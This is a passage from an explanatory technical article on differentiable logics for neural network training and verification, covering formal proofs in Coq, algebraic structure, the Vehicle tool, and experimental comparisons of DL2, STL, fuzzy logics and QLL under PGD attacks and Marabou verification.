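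Another gap was in Varnai and Dimarogonas's proof that STL has shadow-lifting, meaning that the score of an "and" improves when one of its parts does. Their sketch covered only the case where the lowest score is positive. The negative case matters more for training, because a negative score means that a condition fails. Affeldt and colleagues proved that case. They started from equal scores, changed one of them by h, and computed the limit of the change in the whole score divided by h as h approaches 0. For n parts, the limit is 1/n whether h is positive or negative. The calculation needs L'Hôpital's rule, a standard theorem about limits of fractions, which they had to add to Coq's mathematical library.

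A proof assistant checks a statement exactly as written, even if it does not cover the intended case. The printed lemma for the negative case assumes that the common score p is positive, but STL uses this formula only when the lowest score is negative. The result still holds because the calculation is the same for negative p.

### Algebra and proof rules

The 2026 paper more than doubled the formalisation, from about 4,300 lines to 9,400, and asked what general laws the logics obey. Affeldt and colleagues used residuated lattices, structures that logicians had long used to study fuzzy logics. A residuated lattice has an order with a minimum and a maximum, a further "and" written ⊙, and an implication that fits it:

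x ⊙ y ≤ z exactly when y ≤ (x ⇒ z)

So x ⇒ z is the largest score that, when joined to x, gives a result no greater than z. In the product version, 0.8 ⇒ 0.6 is 0.75, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

They proved that all four fuzzy logics form residuated lattices, and that DL2 does too once it has a suitable implication. In DL2's original sign convention, the value of "A ⇒ B" is now max(B − A, 0), the amount by which the conclusion's violation exceeds the premise's. This suits robustness much better than the product of 784 small factors. Inside the cube the premise's violation is zero, so the implication equals the conclusion's violation.

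Outside the cube, the new implication differs from ordinary logic, where an implication with a false premise is true. With f(x) = 3x, for example, the input x = 0.2 violates the premise by 0.1 and the conclusion by 0.4, yet the implication scores 0.3, which counts as a violation. Training would therefore still have to restrict its search to the cube.

STL is not a residuated lattice, because its "and" is not associative. As ν grows, the "and" approaches the minimum (with ν = 10, scores of −0.2 and −0.1 already give −0.199). The limiting logic, STL∞, is associative and is a residuated lattice, but it loses shadow-lifting.

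Affeldt and colleagues also gave DL2 and STL∞ their first sequent calculi, which are systems of rules for deriving statements of the form "P follows from Q". In DL2, such a statement is valid if the total violation in P is no greater than the total in Q. Adding an unneeded assumption to Q is therefore allowed, since it can't lower Q's total. Using an assumption twice is not allowed, because the conclusion's violation could then be double that of the assumption.

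Some rules produce a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be valid. Suppose P follows from Q₁ and R₁, and S follows from Q₂ and R₂. The "communication" rule concludes that P follows from Q₁ and Q₂, or S follows from R₁ and R₂. If the violation of Q₂ is at least that of R₁, replacing R₁ with Q₂ keeps the total violation of the premises high enough for P to follow. Otherwise, replacing Q₂ with R₁ does the same for S. The rule relies on the fact that any two numbers can be ordered.

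The calculus for DL2 leaves out "not" and the multiplying "or" that Fischer and colleagues introduced. Its "or" takes the better of two scores. The calculus for STL∞ also leaves out "not", because the usual rules for "not" are unsound in that logic. Affeldt and colleagues proved that the basic lattice laws are derivable in both calculi, but they did not prove that every valid statement is derivable.

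"Sound" also has a different meaning in this part of the work. A calculus is sound if it derives only statements that are valid for the scores. Soundness in this sense does not show that a formula with a perfect score is true in ordinary logic. The 2026 paper calls that property adequacy and leaves it to future work for formulas with comparisons.

The 2024 soundness results for the Gödel and product versions do not carry over to the paper's new definitions, because the new "not" can give a false formula a perfect score. This "not" gives 1 if its input is exactly 0, and 0 otherwise. Since 5 ≤ 3 has a truth value of 0.75, "not (5 ≤ 3)" scores 0, so the false formula "not not (5 ≤ 3)" scores 1.

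### Losses that are small but not zero

Capucci and colleagues object that soundness at a perfect score is of little use, because in practice the loss is never exactly 0. A theorem about zero loss gives no information about a network with a loss of 0.01, and it doesn't explain why reducing the loss from 0.2 to 0.1 should help.

"Never" is too strong for DL2 at a single input, where the loss reaches 0 once the comparison holds. But the objection is hard to answer for a "for all" property, because the theorem requires the loss to be 0 over the whole cube, and a loss of 0 at the inputs the search finds does not establish that.

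Their answer is to make proof itself a matter of degree. In QLL each axiom carries a number and each rule an arithmetic operation, so that every proof has a value. The degree to which a formula is provable is the least upper bound of the values of all its proofs. Capucci and colleagues then prove an equation for the loss:

e^(−loss) = the degree to which the specification follows from a theory describing the verification problem

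They call this the first quantitative adequacy theorem for a differentiable logic. A loss of 0 corresponds to a degree of 1. The two violations of 0.2 and 0.1 have a QLL loss of 0.231 with p = 10, which corresponds to a degree of 0.794. Reducing the loss always raises the degree, so intermediate values now have a logical meaning.

Even with the theorem, a low loss does not guarantee that a specification holds in the ordinary true-or-false sense. Here the specification is violated even though its degree is 0.794, so a yes-or-no answer still requires a verifier. The theorem also covers only specifications without quantifiers, which excludes the "for all" over inputs in ε-δ-robustness.

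## Vehicle and the results of training

Vehicle compiles a single specification into both a training loss and queries for a verifier such as Marabou. Its developers include Matthew Daggitt, Wen Kokke, Robert Atkey and Komendantskaya. In 2023, Ślusarz and colleagues built LDL into it.

### From one text to a loss and a set of queries

One example is ε-δ-robustness for a network f that sorts 784-pixel images into ten classes. The specification declares f as a function with 784 inputs and ten outputs but omits its weights, so the same specification applies before and after training.

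The type checker first confirms that all the vector lengths match. Daggitt, Atkey and colleagues also designed it to reject specifications that the verifier cannot handle, such as those that multiply two unknown inputs.

For training, the user chooses a differentiable logic, and Vehicle compiles the specification to a loss function in Python. LDL made this step modular, so adding a logic to the compiler requires only new rules for comparisons and words such as "and". Handling "for all" over images also requires a search for the worst input, and Ślusarz and colleagues left good search methods to future work. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues noted in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (May 2025) that Vehicle's algorithm for producing training objectives was still not final.

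For verification, the compiler negates the property, so that the verifier looks for an input that violates it. Around a fixed image x̂, the output f(x̂) is a list of ten known numbers. A violation is an x within ε of x̂ for which some class j has

f(x)ⱼ > f(x̂)ⱼ + δ or f(x)ⱼ < f(x̂)ⱼ − δ

With ten classes, this gives twenty cases, each a query made of linear inequalities. If Marabou shows that no query has a solution, the network is robust around x̂. If a query has a solution, that solution is a counterexample, and the designers can retrain the network and run the same queries again.

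Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda, another proof assistant, that the translation into queries is sound and complete for suitably typed specifications. The proof does not cover the translation into losses.

The published experiments have not yet tested both training and verification with Vehicle. In the 2026 QLL study, Flinkow and colleagues used Vehicle only for verification. They trained with their own framework, in which each property is a short piece of Python code, so they apparently had to write every property twice, which Vehicle is meant to avoid.

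### The first comparisons

For a small test in their LPAR paper, Ślusarz and colleagues trained a two-layer network to classify MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and varied the weights α and β of the data loss and the logical loss. They scored robustness at random inputs instead of searching for the worst one. They call these tests preliminary, plot the results without a table, and report only that the results broadly match earlier trends. Random inputs rarely reveal a violation, so the test provides little evidence about which logic is best.

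In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) of Maynooth University compared DL2 with several fuzzy logics by training image classifiers with each. One property encoded similarities between classes. For example, if a network gives "car" a probability of at least 1/10, it must rate "truck" at least as likely as "dog". The researchers checked such properties only on images in the data sets and did not search for violations near those images.

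On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a network trained without logic satisfied the similarity property for 48.7% of images. DL2 raised this to 52.2% and the best fuzzy version raised it to 90.7%, while prediction accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both cases. But these figures depend heavily on the weight of the logical loss. The group tried a range of weights for each logic and kept the one with the best results, which was 0.4 for DL2 and as high as 10 for one of the fuzzy versions. With a poor choice of weight, a logic that should do well could score lower than one that should do badly, and the group thought a poor weight was the most likely reason for DL2's low score.

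On clothing images, one fuzzy version raised satisfaction of the property from 84.3% to 97.3%, but prediction accuracy fell from 77.6% to 64.6%. An "if" statement is true whenever its premise is false, so a network can satisfy the property by becoming less confident about the class in the premise. This may partly explain the results.

The follow-up study, *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning with Logical Constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024), addressed two of these weaknesses. It used PGD to search for violations and replaced the hand-picked weights with GradNorm, which adjusts the weights during training so that neither loss dominates. For ε-δ-robustness on MNIST, satisfaction at the inputs PGD found rose from 32.4% to 95.4% with DL2 and 96.6% with fuzzy logic. On German traffic signs, with a much larger network, it rose from 28.5% to 56.5% with DL2 and 68.8% with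 fuzzy logic. Prediction accuracy did not drop noticeably on either data set.

Prediction accuracy fell much further with another property, which required each group of related traffic signs, such as speed limits, to have a combined probability close to 0 or close to 1. Satisfaction of the property rose from 22% to between 75% and 99%, depending on the logic, but accuracy fell from 57% to between 28% and 35%. Of the logics, Gödel did best on both measures, even though its "and" lacks shadow-lifting.

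For the 2025 journal version, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan also ran a verifier on the trained networks. The results were so poor that Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues cited the study when they wrote that loss-based methods provide "(almost) no formal guarantees". In a small test that Flinkow's group presented the same year, DL2 training raised the share of inputs that withstood a PGD search from 8.7% to 37.7%, but the verifier proved the property at none of 49 inputs. When the group trained with its own new logic, the verifier proved the property at all 66 inputs.

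### A drone controller

The ε-cube suits images because all pixels use the same scale. A controller's inputs may be speeds, angles and positions, each with its own sensible range. The 2025 framework therefore lets PGD search any box with separate fixed limits for each input.

Flinkow and colleagues used differentiable logics to train a neural network controller for a gliding drone modelled on the flying seeds of the Javan cucumber. The network has hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. It takes six measurements as input and outputs the position of the drone's centre of mass, a number between 0.181 and 0.193. One property requires an output between 0.184 and 0.19 when the drone is near its intended path and at a suitable angle. The network trained without logic satisfied this property at 23.4% of random inputs and at none of the inputs PGD found. With DL2, these figures rose to 100% and 95.3%.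 With the fuzzy logics, the network satisfied the property at 100% of random inputs and at between 82.8% and 85.9% of the inputs PGD found.

The ranking changed for a Lipschitz property, which limits how fast the output can change. At the inputs PGD found, satisfaction rose from 0% to 71.9% with DL2 and 93.8% with fuzzy logic. But the controller's typical error also grew, from 3% of the output range to 15% with DL2 and 18% with fuzzy logic.

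All the satisfaction percentages for the drone are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that they come from 64 test states. If so, each state accounts for about 1.6 percentage points. The paper reports no repeated runs and no verification, so small differences between the logics mean little.

### Why surviving an attack is weaker than verification

An attack on a trained network uses PGD, which can miss violations that a verifier would find. The choice of loss can make this worse. DL2 and fuzzy losses are usually flat where the property holds, so an attack that starts at such a point may stop there, and the network may pass the test despite a nearby violation.

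The QLL study measured this effect by attacking each network once with the loss it was trained on and once with a QLL loss. It then ran Marabou on a fixed random subset of the test images, with a time limit of 30 seconds per case. The following table gives percentages averaged over five training runs, with standard deviations for the verified share. "Undecided" means Marabou ran out of time.

| Property and data | Training | Prediction accuracy | Survives attack with own loss | Survives attack with QLL loss | Verified | Undecided |
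|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness, MNIST, ε = 0.2 | Data only | 97.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 26.4 |
| | Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.4 |
| | STL, ν = 5 | 97.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 4.0 |
| | QLL, p = 5 | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 30.0 |
| Clothing and footwear, Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Data only | 87.4 | – | 35.8 | 19.0 ± 0.0 | 1.8 |
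| | DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 36.6 |
| | STL, ν = 1 | 87.0 | 99.8 | 58.3 | 28.4 ± 16.0 | 34.4 |
| | QLL, p = 1 | 84.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 97.4 ± 2.5 | 2.0 |
| | QLL, p = 5 | 85.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 ± 12.3 | 12.0 |

When the attack on the Gödel network uses the Gödel loss, it finds no violation near 94.7% of MNIST images, so the network looks robust. With a QLL loss, the attack finds a violation near almost every image. The networks trained with the other three fuzzy logics show the same pattern, and Marabou verified none of their images.

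### What QLL achieved

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, QLL reached 23.2 ± 9.6% verified classification robustness at ε = 0.2, while DL2 and STL reached 0%. The clothing and footwear property is more lenient. A network may confuse a shirt with a coat, but the correct class of a garment must outscore every kind of footwear, and vice versa.

Timeouts do not explain QLL's lead. The true share of inputs that satisfy the property lies between the share for which Marabou proved it and the share on which the attacks failed. On MNIST, that range is roughly 46% to 68% for QLL and 10% to 23% for DL2. These limits are approximate because the attacks covered the whole test set and Marabou only part of it. For clothing and footwear, the ranges are 97% to 99% for QLL with p = 1 and 31% to 62% for DL2.

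QLL's lead over DL2 on the clothing and footwear property was smaller when the networks were verified in smaller cubes. With ε halved to 0.05, the DL2 networks satisfied the property in the cubes around 85.6% of images, compared with 99.6% for QLL with p = 1. On MNIST, the gap remained wide at half the training radius, with 38.6% for DL2 and 88.2% for QLL.

The results also vary a great deal between runs. On MNIST, DL2's average of 10.4% with a standard deviation of 21.6 over five runs is only possible if one run reached about 50% and the other four stayed near zero. DL2's best run was therefore about as good as QLL's average. The difference between the two averages is about 2.5 times its standard error, so QLL probably has a real advantage, but its size is very uncertain. For clothing and footwear with p = 1, the difference is almost eight times its standard error. The 97.4% is the best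 result from four settings of p, but even the lowest, 87.2%, is far above DL2's result.

The MNIST result has a simpler interpretation that the study does not test. Let yᵢ be the network's score for class i and let c be the correct class. With p = 1, QLL's loss for classification robustness is

log Σ e^(yᵢ − y_c) = −log(e^(y_c) ÷ Σ e^(yᵢ))

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy loss. Reducing it at the worst input in the cube is ordinary adversarial training, a standard way of making image classifiers robust. The version with p = 5 differs only in multiplying the scores by five first and dividing the result by five. The study's baseline uses no adversarial training, so the experiment shows that QLL beats other differentiable logics on this property, but not that it beats ordinary adversarial training. The clothing and footwear result is better evidence that a logic is useful, because ordinary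 adversarial training does not target that property.

### Where QLL did not lead

The paper's tables show identical results for QLL and STL on one property, which requires only that the correct class's score stay above a fixed threshold. Both reached 93.4% verified on MNIST and 99.0% on Fashion-MNIST, while DL2 reached 24.2% and 15.2%. QLL and STL match because the property is a single comparison and both logics score comparisons in the same way. This tie contradicts the claim in the introduction that QLL verifies at substantially higher rates than every competitor on every property tested.

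This comparison is still useful because it involves no "and" or "or". DL2's deficit must therefore come from its rule for "≤", which gives no gradient once the condition holds. The high percentages mean little, however, because a network can pass the threshold by adding the same constant to all ten scores, which doesn't change any prediction.

The remaining experiments used 340 photographs of dice, 68 of them for testing. Each photograph shows three faces, which the network must identify. Opposite faces of a die are never visible together, so one property requires that the network never predict both. At ε = 4/255, the best QLL setting reached 82.9 ± 7.2% verified and the best STL setting 82.4 ± 18.9%. With both parameters at 5, STL reached 73.5% and QLL 69.7%. DL2 reached 13.5%, only slightly more than the 12.4% for training on data alone.

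On this property, the Gödel and Łukasiewicz versions match the data-only networks to the last digit in both prediction accuracy and verified share, so their losses probably had no effect on training. An obvious reason for Gödel is that the property consists of negated predictions, and Gödel negation gives no gradient.

A stricter property requires the network to predict exactly one face from each opposite pair. Neither logic came close to making the network do this reliably. QLL reached 14.7 ± 10.3% and STL 10.6 ± 9.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Training on data alone gave 6.2%.

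### Competing explanations and small networks

Flinkow and colleagues suggest that QLL's unbounded range, smooth approximation of the maximum, and shadow-lifting may explain its results, but the experiments do not isolate the effect of each property. STL also has an unbounded range and approximates the minimum, yet it did much worse than QLL on classification robustness. Among the fuzzy logics, Gödel uses the exact minimum, Yager approximates it, and the product version does neither, but all three did about equally badly, with no visible benefit from the product version's shadow-lifting.

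The networks were also very small, with two convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, followed by two ordinary layers. The convolutional layers had only 4 and 8 channels. Flinkow and colleagues chose this size to keep verification with Marabou feasible. Even so, verification took almost nine days of computing, compared with less than four for training, and many cases ran out of time. They call the experiments "purely demonstrative". The results show that the choice of logic can determine whether a small network is verifiable, but they give no direct evidence about networks too large for Marabou to check.
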